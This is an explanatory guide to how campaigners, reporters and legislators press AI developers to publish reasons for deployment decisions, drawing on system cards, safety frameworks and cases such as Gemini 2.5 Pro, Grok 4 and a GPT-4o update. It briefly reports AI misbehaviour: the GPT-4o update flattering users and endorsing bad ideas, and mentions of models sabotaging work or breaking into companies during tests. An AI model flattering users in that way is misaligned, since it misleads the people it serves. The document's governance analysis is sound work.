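# How outside critics can compel AI developers to publish written justifications for deployment decisions

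## What a written deployment justification is, and how to tell whether pressure produced it

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to deploy a model and when to hold it back. A written deployment justification is a document in which the developer states such a decision, the evidence it had, the standard it applied, and why the evidence did or did not meet that standard. Few laws require all of this, but people outside the companies try to get it by campaigning, asking questions in the press or in parliament, passing laws, suing, or using their position as investors. These justifications matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about what such a model can do.

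### The decisions and the people who take them

Developers make deployment decisions before, during and after launch. A developer can release a model to everyone at once, or in stages, adding users as it learns how the model behaves. It can restrict access to chosen customers. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Business Standard's September 2026 article *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. A developer can also withdraw a model that people already use, or withhold one it has finished.

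Outsiders are most likely to miss a decision to use a model internally, because there is no launch to notice. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In it, OpenAI also mentions holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's standing policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and recommends a course. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. A committee of the board can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse decisions or order a different course. So when OpenAI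 writes that its Safety Advisory Group was satisfied, it is reporting the view of its advisers rather than of whoever made the decision.

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its safety policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about it afterwards. The only exception in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the board and the trust must both approve the company's written risk assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

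### The documents a critic will meet

The most common written deployment justification is the system card (some companies call it a model card), a report that the developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an explainer for general readers, traces the idea to a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, who envisioned a page or two, similar to a warning label on food. Cards for frontier models now run to dozens of pages. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts.

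The AI Downside stresses that cards disclose very little about training data. A company can also fill a card with scores without explaining why it thought them good enough, which is a worse gap for anyone who wants its reasons. The company writes the card itself, and independent audits are rare.

The safety framework behind the card is a standing policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it must do before release at each level of risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and 11 other companies have followed. A framework sets the standard but doesn't record how a particular model measured up to it. Its promises make it useful to critics. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" along with the test results,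 though it reserves the right to redact or summarise. That is close to a promise of a written justification. But Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so a dated copy would help anyone who means to rely on the wording.

A company may also have more than one framework. Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says its compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The blogger thezvi goes through Calvin's list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

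Anthropic's risk reports come closer to giving reasons. In each one, the company must explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The *Risk Report* (2026) from August sets out the company's case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, followed by a section on limitations. A reader who rejects one claim can work out which other parts of the case depend on it.

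Anthropic's reports come out every three to six months rather than with each new model. Someone who asks about a single release may therefore have to wait, unless the model is so much more capable than its predecessors that Anthropic must analyze it separately. Anthropic may also redact the reports for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or for public safety, though it promises to acknowledge each redaction.

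A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear engineers wrote safety cases long before AI companies did, and OpenAI lists them among the processes it has introduced. A safety case is the document closest in form to a deployment justification, but a developer can write one for its own reviewers and never publish it.

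The remaining two come from regulation. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Signatories of the EU code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and is written for officials. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, has headings for how a company decides that a risk is acceptable, what goes into the Model Report, and who is responsible. A developer that filled those in candidly would have written most of a justification, though the public may well never read it.

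### Five things to look for

Titles are a poor guide, then, to whether a document contains reasons. A justification has five parts:

1. The decision: what the company did, with which model and for which users.
2. The evidence it had at the time.
3. The standard it applied, such as a threshold in its safety framework.
4. The reasoning that leads from the evidence to the standard, including the evidence that points the other way.
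5. Who decided.

A list of test results supplies only the evidence. It is a description.

Both kinds of writing appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February with a programming model. In the part on hacking, OpenAI says it decided to launch the model and treat it as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that brings extra safeguards. It defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The evidence includes three sets of tests. In one, which simulated network attacks, the model succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with about 53% for its predecessor.

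OpenAI then gives reasoning that an outsider can dispute. It explains that a model must do well on all three sets to count as High, that doing so is still not proof, and that this was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI could not rule the capability out, so it assumed the model had it. It also reports that the model solved none of the challenges in one outside evaluation, which is evidence against the classification.

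The card gives less detail about who made the decision. OpenAI reports that the Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, but under the framework that finding is advice. OpenAI also explains that the group relied on an internal report, and the card includes only a public summary of it.

The same card explains much less about whether the model could speed up AI research. OpenAI defines the High threshold as the performance of a capable mid-career research engineer, presents two tests, and concludes that the results rule out High. It doesn't give a score that would have led to the opposite conclusion. Since a card can pass on one risk and fail on another, it makes sense to judge the justification for each decision separately.

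### What a critic can come away with

Pressure on a company can end in roughly five ways, from least to most:

1. Silence. This includes "no comment" and replies that only restate a commitment to safety.
2. A statement to a reporter. OpenAI officials briefed journalists on Astra by conference call, describing its abilities and the extra safeguards. They declined, Business Standard noted, to give specifics about the limited release.
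3. A late description. The company publishes test results after people have been using the model for weeks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI with Grok 4 in 2025.
4. Published reasons. On the day of that conference call the company also put out OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in which it explained that new evidence had convinced it the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that stronger safeguards had to follow.
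5. Records produced under legal compulsion. These are the emails, minutes and test logs that a company hands over because an official has issued an investigative subpoena (a legally binding demand for documents or answers, before or during a case) or because a lawsuit has reached discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other its relevant documents.

The order reflects how much a critic has extracted, and the top result isn't always the most useful. Internal records can show what people thought at the time, which a text written for publication may not. But a court often seals them or the official who demanded them keeps them private, and nobody wrote them to explain the decision to the public. Published reasons are more useful to a campaigner who wants an explanation everyone can read.

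### Whether the pressure produced it

Companies rarely admit that critics moved them, so the judgement usually rests on circumstantial evidence. Timing is the obvious starting point but the weakest evidence. The demand has to come long enough before the document for the company to have written it in response; a 200-page report that appears three days after an open letter was already in draft. It also matters whether the company had already promised the document. The contents are stronger evidence than the date. If the company answers the specific question critics asked, especially one it had never addressed before, the document is hard to explain as routine. The final test is to compare the company's conduct with what it did for earlier models, and with what its rivals did at the time, when nobody was pressing them.

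An invented company, Northlight, shows how the order of events can mislead.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Two years earlier | Northlight promises in its safety framework to publish a system card within 60 days of every release |
| 3 March | Northlight releases a new model |
| 20 March | Campaigners publish an open letter asking why it did not wait for outside testers to finish |
| 9 April | A national newspaper covers the letter |
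| 28 April | Northlight publishes the system card |

The letter almost certainly changed nothing, although the campaigners announce a victory. The card came out 56 days after release, within the promised limit, and the cards for Northlight's last two models took 55 and 58 days. It contains test results but nothing about the outside testers.

Suppose the card had included a page on why Northlight went ahead with deployment before the testers finished, and no earlier card had included such a page. The letter would then deserve credit for that page, though still not for the rest of the card.

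In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. A critic who had demanded such a report in January would have had a weak claim to have caused it, because Anthropic had already committed to these reports when it launched an earlier model, as it explains in the public log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The same log contains a rare acknowledgement of outside influence. In April, Anthropic reworded two passages of the policy after readers pointed out that they were unclear. Evidence of outside influence is about as clear here as it ever gets, but the effect was small, since by Anthropic's own account neither change significantly altered the policy's substance.

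A reporter's question seems to have had more effect at Google. In September 2026 the company disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The disclosure followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The months of delay suggest that the inquiry prompted the disclosure, but Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-ins that summer, which gave Google another reason to come forward. Google described the incident but did not justify any decision.

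The hardest recent case to judge is Anthropic's essay of 30 November 2026, in which chief executive Dario Amodei explained why the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks. The decision concerned training, which comes before deployment. Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had led a public statement on Anthropic's risk-taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). That order is consistent with pressure having produced the essay, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and on the day of the statement OpenAI had published its own account of holding models back.

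According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one. That denial leaves open whether critics influenced the decision. They may well have, but nothing public shows that they did.

### Who the critics are

Campaigners and journalists can embarrass a developer and hold it to its promises, but they have no legal power over it, so it doesn't have to reply to them. An individual legislator writing a letter is in much the same position, though a legislature can pass a law, and in some countries its committees can demand documents. Regulators and prosecutors can issue binding demands within the limits set by statute. Litigants can use a court's power to compel disclosure, but only if their case reaches discovery.

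Investors are an intermediate case. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it risks lawsuits if the filing misleads buyers. Anthropic filed one before its share sale in November 2026. An S-1 covers risks to buyers of the shares, which overlap only partly with the reasons for deploying a model.

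Outside reviewers may see more than these critics can without a court order. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. When Anthropic commissions a formal external review, it picks the reviewers with the trust's approval, gives them a nearly unredacted text, and allows them to publish their disagreements.

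## Public campaigns that hold a company to its own promises

Campaigners can't order an AI company to publish anything, but most of the large companies have already promised to publish reports on their models. Holding a company to such a promise takes few resources, and campaigners don't have to argue about what the company should do, because it has already made the commitment. The method has five steps: finding a dated promise, recording how the company broke it, publishing the record with signatories the company will find hard to ignore, asking one question the company could answer, and setting a deadline for the answer.

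The first step is harder than it looks, because the promises are loosely worded.

### The White House and Seoul promises

AI campaigners mostly rely on two sets of public, voluntary commitments that no court enforces as such. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made the first set of eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. One of the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to have both company staff and outside experts red-team new models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behaviour.

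The sixth promise is the one that should produce documents. According to a summary by SSTI, an American nonprofit that works on innovation policy, companies "will publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote what belongs in those reports, including safety evaluations, significant limitations, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Publishing those test results comes close to justifying deployment, but the signatories can keep the promise without explaining why the results led them to judge a model fit to deploy.

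The second set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not signed the White House promises. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

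Two of the Seoul promises concern openness. Companies promise to provide "public transparency" on how they carry out the rest (commitment VII) and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks (commitment VIII).

The companies also promised to explain their general policies, but not their decisions to release particular models. They agreed to explain how they had set their thresholds, and to publish their reasons if they later changed their approach to risk.

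| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | A report on each significant new public release, with safety evaluations and test results | A safety framework, information on how it applies the framework, and an account of outsiders' part in it |
| Models covered | Those more powerful than anything on the market at the time | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
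| Deadline for a report on one model | None | None |
| What it may hold back | Findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish | Whatever would raise risk, or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit |

The lack of a deadline is a serious weakness. A company can publish its report a month late and still claim to have kept its word, and the critic then has to argue about what delay is reasonable.

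A second way for companies to avoid publishing is to argue that a model falls outside the definition of the models covered, as OpenAI did in spring 2025. It announced that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, its new model, because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Both promises apply only to models at or beyond the frontier, so OpenAI had a respectable case, even though people may well have wanted a report on a model that so many programmers were about to use. A critic who accused it of breaking either promise would have spent the campaign arguing over the definition of a frontier model.

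The White House wording changed slightly in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. The new version covered any model more powerful than the same company's best existing model, even if a rival had something better. The version a company signed therefore matters, and Google and OpenAI signed the July one.

### How well the companies had kept their word

Before accusing one company, a campaigner needs to know how the others behave. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase from the original text. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company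 by its flagship model.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, for 480 scores in all. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the promises. A company can easily dispute a claim that it broke a promise when two people using the same rubric can't agree on whether it did.

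The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The scores on reporting matter more here. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. The reporting indicator closest to a deployment justification covers the results of adversarial testing used to judge fitness for deployment, and only Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI met it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported both. Amazon described how it red-teamed its models but not what it found, and Google met every reporting indicator except the one on adversarial testing.

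A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof, which makes the scores on some promises hard to interpret. For example, a company can guard its models against theft very well and sensibly keep its methods secret. The problem is much smaller for promises to report, because keeping them means publishing something. A point is also easier to earn than it sounds, because the researchers gave companies credit for meeting a minimum standard, even when their other conduct suggested they weren't keeping the promise.

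The study's evidence ends in December 2024. Google received its point for safety evaluations based on earlier models, but in March 2025 it launched a new flagship model without safety evaluations.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The dates below come from reporting in *Fortune* and TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a short dossier by PauseAI, which campaigns for a moratorium on frontier AI.

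| Date in 2025 | Days since release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google opens the model to the public as an "experimental" release, with no safety information |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells *Fortune* that it tested the model before release and that model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini tells the news site TechCrunch that there is no card because the release is experimental |
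| 9 April | 15 | *Fortune* reports the missing card, and that Google did not say whether any government had tested the model |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a first model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands it to 17 pages, with details of specific evaluations and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 30 June | 97 | PauseAI holds a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters |
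| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI publishes a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians |

PauseAI linked to archived copies of the card as it stood in mid-April and at the start of May. Google put the expanded card at the same web address as the first one, so without a saved copy, nobody could have shown that the first version didn't mention outside testers. The first version's length is uncertain because *Fortune* counted six pages and TIME counted eight.

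Google's explanation for the delay was weak. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, said that experimental launches let the company release a model in a limited way, gather feedback and publish a model card when the finished version launched. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Nolan and Kahn judged that the model was almost certainly powerful enough for the White House promise to apply.

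The signatories of the 29 August letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, came from several parties and included former defence secretary Des Browne, digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. Browne's experience makes it hard to dismiss him as someone who doesn't understand security. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies but had picked Google because DeepMind is based in London.

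Nolan lists their three demands. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to commit to a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models. They also wanted it to name the governments and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

### What the letter could have caused

The letter appeared 135 days after the first card, 123 days after the expanded card, and after the June report, so it can't have caused any of them.

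Journalists have a better claim to credit for the April card, though not a strong one. Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that a card was coming, a week before the article appeared. The card came out on the same day that Google relabelled the model from "experimental" to "preview", which roughly fits the plan Doshi had described. Press attention may have sped up its release. The addition of 28 April looks more like a response to critics. One governance expert had called the first card "meager", and 12 days later Google published more than twice as many pages, including a sentence on outside testers, a subject reporters had been asking about.

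The letter did elicit a fact. TIME saw the letter before publication and again asked Google who had tested the model, a question the company had not answered. Google first replied in general terms, saying that "our models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take that to mean that the institute had tested the model before its public release.

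Google confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. It also said that three other outside groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received the model. The first statement wasn't false, since a company can go on developing a model after releasing it. But a campaigner who accepted it would have missed the most important fact, which was that the institute didn't get the model until after the release. It would be hard to answer a question about dates with such a general assurance.

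PauseAI and TIME share the credit for this. PauseAI supplied the signatories and the news, and TIME could put the question to a company that wanted its side in the story. The result was a statement to a reporter, which is more than silence but less than compelled records. Google did not publish its reasons for releasing the model before the institute had seen it, and the signatories hadn't asked it to.

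Google's later conduct is better evidence that the letter had an effect. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK institute early access, and it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside assessors. That is close to the third demand, and Google had not done it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the European Union's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect in August, and California had passed SB 53 in September. Google therefore had several reasons to be more open, and the letter was probably one of the smaller ones.

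### Which promise did Google break?

Google maintains that it kept all its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, but the signatories called the delay a "failure to honour" them. PauseAI chose its charges carefully in its dossier, accusing Google of violating the spirit of commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating commitment VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders.

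The first charge is hard to support from the text of the commitments. Companies agreed to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, but they did not agree to publish the assessment by any particular date. They agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

The institute's late access doesn't settle the matter either. The Seoul text mentions evaluations by a company's home government, which it defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so the British institute falls under the vaguer heading of other bodies. Four leading developers had made a more specific promise at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when they agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported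 in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the institute the promised access.

The charge under commitment VIII is much stronger. Google had promised to explain whether and how governments took part in its risk assessments. Reporters asked it directly in April, and it didn't answer until late August. Google could reply that this promise has no deadline either, but a company isn't explaining anything while it ignores a direct question for more than four months. Silence is easier to prove than unreasonable delay, because a campaigner can produce a copy of the question.

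Nolan and Kahn relied mainly on the White House promise, which was the best choice for the missing card. Google had agreed to publish reports on significant public releases, but it left one without a report for 22 days. Its only available defence was that the release was "experimental". The signatories had a good answer, which was that anyone could use the model, whatever its label.

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. Delays at other companies don't excuse a broken promise, but they make any single company harder to shame.

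### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, which made the omission an easy story to write. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed or would appear, and xAI did not reply. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

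Much of the criticism came from researchers at rival companies. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of reporting "reckless" and a departure from what other developers did. He wrote, "One wonders what evals they ran," and wondered whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Researchers at rival companies know what a proper safety report contains and how long it takes to write, so xAI couldn't tell them that the work was impossible. But they work for xAI's competitors, and OpenAI had itself been late with a report five months earlier.

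xAI did produce a card for Grok 4, dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. It reported test results, and so belongs with the late descriptions. TIME still wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either the magazine missed the card, or xAI put it online later than the date on its first page. In both cases the lesson for a campaigner is the same. Anyone who accuses a company of publishing nothing should search the company's own website on the day the accusation goes out, and keep a dated copy of what is there. A single overlooked file can let the company turn the argument to its critics' carelessness.

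Outsiders can't tell whether the criticism led xAI to publish the card, though the company's earlier behaviour suggests it did. Nolan noted that xAI had also released previous versions of Grok without disclosing safety tests, so publishing a card for Grok 4 was a change. Marks had asked which evaluations xAI had run, and the card listed evaluations. Six weeks was also long enough to write a card in response. But at the end of July xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, which had its own documentation requirements, so the criticism and the code both gave xAI a reason to publish within a few weeks of each other.

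The case for outside influence is still stronger with xAI than with Google's April card, because Google had published cards before and had told reporters that another was coming, while xAI had done neither.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The fullest written reasons from this period came from a case in which nobody was enforcing a promise. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praising bad ideas and agreeing with whatever they told it. People posted screenshots, the press reported on them, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

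OpenAI published a short first post about it the next day, attributing the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback from users. In a second post, on 2 May, it described the decision to release the update. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

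OpenAI then explained that it could have held back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, or launched it because the measurements were favourable. It launched the update, and in the post it called this the wrong decision. It also admitted that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, and promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the measurements are favourable.

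The post contains four of the five parts of a justification. It gives the decision, the evidence on both sides, and the reasoning for putting one side above the other. It also implies a clear enough standard, which is that favourable measurements outweighed unmeasured doubts. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not name the person who decided. Few system cards are as informative about a decision, and this decision concerned a routine update far below the threshold of the White House or Seoul promises.

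OpenAI explained much more here than it did about GPT-4.1 in the same month, partly because the public pressure was greater. Millions of people had the evidence on their own screens, so OpenAI couldn't deny the problem or claim that outsiders lacked the context to understand it. It had also already reversed the decision. Admitting an error is easier once the company has corrected it, and an explanation helps persuade users that it won't happen again. A critic who asks about a model that is still on sale is asking for statements that could be used against the product, and should expect a more guarded reply.

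The timing suggests that outside pressure produced both posts. OpenAI didn't normally explain its updates to GPT-4o in such detail, and it wrote the second post within a week of the release. Even without an organised campaign, the screenshots probably prompted the explanation indirectly, by making the failure impossible to ignore.

### Asking for reasons

Signatories of open letters about AI usually ask for a policy. In the best-known letter, from March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including some of the field's most eminent researchers, but no major laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few weeks later that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and he gave the signatories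 little further response.

A letter of this kind can change what politicians and the public talk about, which may matter more than any document. But it is a poor way to get written reasons. A company can refuse without breaking any promise, and everyone already knows why it would: it disagrees, or it doesn't want to fall behind. The demand also applies to a whole industry, so no single company has to answer.

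In its call for the June protest, PauseAI (2025) stated that its ultimate goal was a moratorium but asked only that Google "honour the promises they've already made". Members of the House of Lords could sign a letter on those terms whether or not they would support a moratorium.

Even so, all three demands in the August letter were for policies. PauseAI and the signatories wanted a new definition of deployment, a timetable for future reports and the names of the testers for each release, and a company can put off all of these indefinitely by saying that it is always reviewing its practices. What got an answer was a narrower question from TIME, about who had tested one model. A letter designed to obtain reasons would have gone one step further, with a question such as this:

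> Did the UK AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, and if not, why did Google release the model without waiting?

This question would have been awkward for Google to answer vaguely. The first half had a yes-or-no answer that Google knew. The second half concerned Google's reasons for a decision it had already made, so it couldn't reply that the matter was still under discussion. Google could also have answered without revealing anything dangerous or commercially secret, so the exceptions in the Seoul text didn't apply. A refusal would have been easy to report in one sentence.

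Critics could put the same question to several companies at once. On the first anniversary of the White House promises, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All except Inflection replied, according to Wang and colleagues. The replies were brief, but no company wants to be listed as the only one that didn't answer, and the anniversary gave Heikkilä a deadline that didn't look arbitrary.

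A deadline works best when it falls on the day of an event that will have reporters writing about the company anyway, such as a hearing, a shareholders' meeting or the launch of the next model. An arbitrary deadline can pass without anyone noticing. The deadline should also leave the company time to write an answer, and two or three weeks is plenty for a question about who tested a model and when.

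### When companies give way

There is little research on campaigns against AI companies, but a good deal on boycotts and protests against other firms. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of press attention, and when their sales or reputation were already falling. This suggests that campaigners would do better to target a company whose sales or reputation is already falling than the one with the worst record.

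A later paper, McDonnell and King's *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), is less encouraging for people who want documents. They examined 221 boycotts from the same period and found that targeted companies made more public statements about their good works after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the press paid more attention and when the company had a better reputation to protect. Many of these statements were meant to dilute the bad publicity, and Google's first reply to TIME about its rigorous safety checks fits that pattern.

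Both studies concern consumer boycotts, which threaten sales more directly than an open letter about a missing model card does. Most customers who pay for Gemini have never read a model card, and the businesses that do read them seldom switch supplier because one was three weeks late. A letter instead threatens the company's standing with governments, its own staff and the researchers it wants to hire. That may be why the signatures of parliamentarians and the scorn of rival researchers had some effect in these cases. It also suggests that letters will work less well against a company that doesn't mind being thought reckless.

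Scorecards have a somewhat better record of helping campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen of an index in which the group Ranking Digital Rights grades technology companies on how they treat users' rights. Kogen read the group's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society organisations. The index helped campaigners because it was easy to understand, newsworthy, and adaptable to different causes. Campaigners can use a score to identify which company to ask for its reasons, and about which promise, though the score is not itself a request for reasons. For instance, they could have asked 11 of the 16 White House signatories why, by the end of 2024, they had shown no public evidence of reporting their safety evaluations.

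## Questions from legislators and ministers

For more than four months, Google ignored reporters who asked whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and broke no law by doing so. Legislators can ask the same questions, and some can make a company answer. In the US Congress, that power depends mostly on which party has the majority. A member of the minority has roughly as much power as a well-connected campaigner, while a committee chair can often order a company to hand over its records.

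### What a company risks by refusing

| Demand in the US Congress | Who can make it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual members | Any member | Bad publicity |
| Committee request | Usually the chair | Possibly a subpoena |
| Subpoena for documents | A committee, or a chair acting for it | A vote on contempt of Congress, or a lawsuit |
| Summons to testify, also by subpoena | The same | The same, though witnesses can decline to incriminate themselves |

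A letter from individual members of Congress looks much like a committee request, so it helps to check who signed. In May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about conflicts of interest at the company and cited the House rule that lets his committee investigate "any matter" at "any time" (Comer, 2026). Members who write on their own behalf have no such rule to cite. Lying in a committee investigation is also a federal crime, even if the committee has sent only a letter.

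If someone defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, whose prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. A conviction carries up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in 2024. Either chamber can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, though this may take years.

A subpoena for documents covers only documents that already exist, so a committee can use one to obtain the minutes of the meeting at which a company approved a launch, but not to make the company write an explanation. To compel an explanation, the committee has to question the decision-makers under oath. A member can also ask for one by letter, but can't require the company to provide it.

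In the United Kingdom, select committees of the House of Commons can summon people and papers, but the House has few ways left to punish a refusal. It last fined someone in 1666. In 2019 it formally admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist who had refused to give evidence to a committee, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser a few months later. A summons also has no force abroad, and most AI chief executives live in California. The Commons still obtained internal Facebook papers in 2018 by demanding them from an American businessman who was visiting London while suing the company. A committee then published about 250 pages of the papers, which a Californian court had sealed.

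In Australia, either house of parliament can punish a refusal as contempt, with up to six months in prison or a fine. A 1987 act caps the fine for a company at 25,000 Australian dollars, which is trivial for a large AI developer. In both countries, a letter from an individual member has no more legal force than in the United States.

### Two requests without legal force

In 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, wrote to leading AI companies asking them to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. She had no power to compel them. The government listed nine areas for the companies to cover, including model testing, security and the reporting of vulnerabilities. By 27 October Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published something.

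The named list and the date probably helped for the same reasons as in *MIT Technology Review*'s anniversary questions about the White House promises. Donelan also had a summit, where a company that had published nothing would have had to explain itself to ministers in person. The request was easy to meet, since companies could mostly describe what they already did.

Donelan's request affected some companies more than others. Anthropic had already published its main safety policy in September. OpenAI's document of 26 October described a framework that it was still writing and published in December, so her deadline may well have led it to describe the framework earlier than it otherwise would have. No company had to explain why it released a particular model, because she hadn't asked for that. A minister could use the same list and the same kind of deadline to ask each company why it released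 its latest model when it did.

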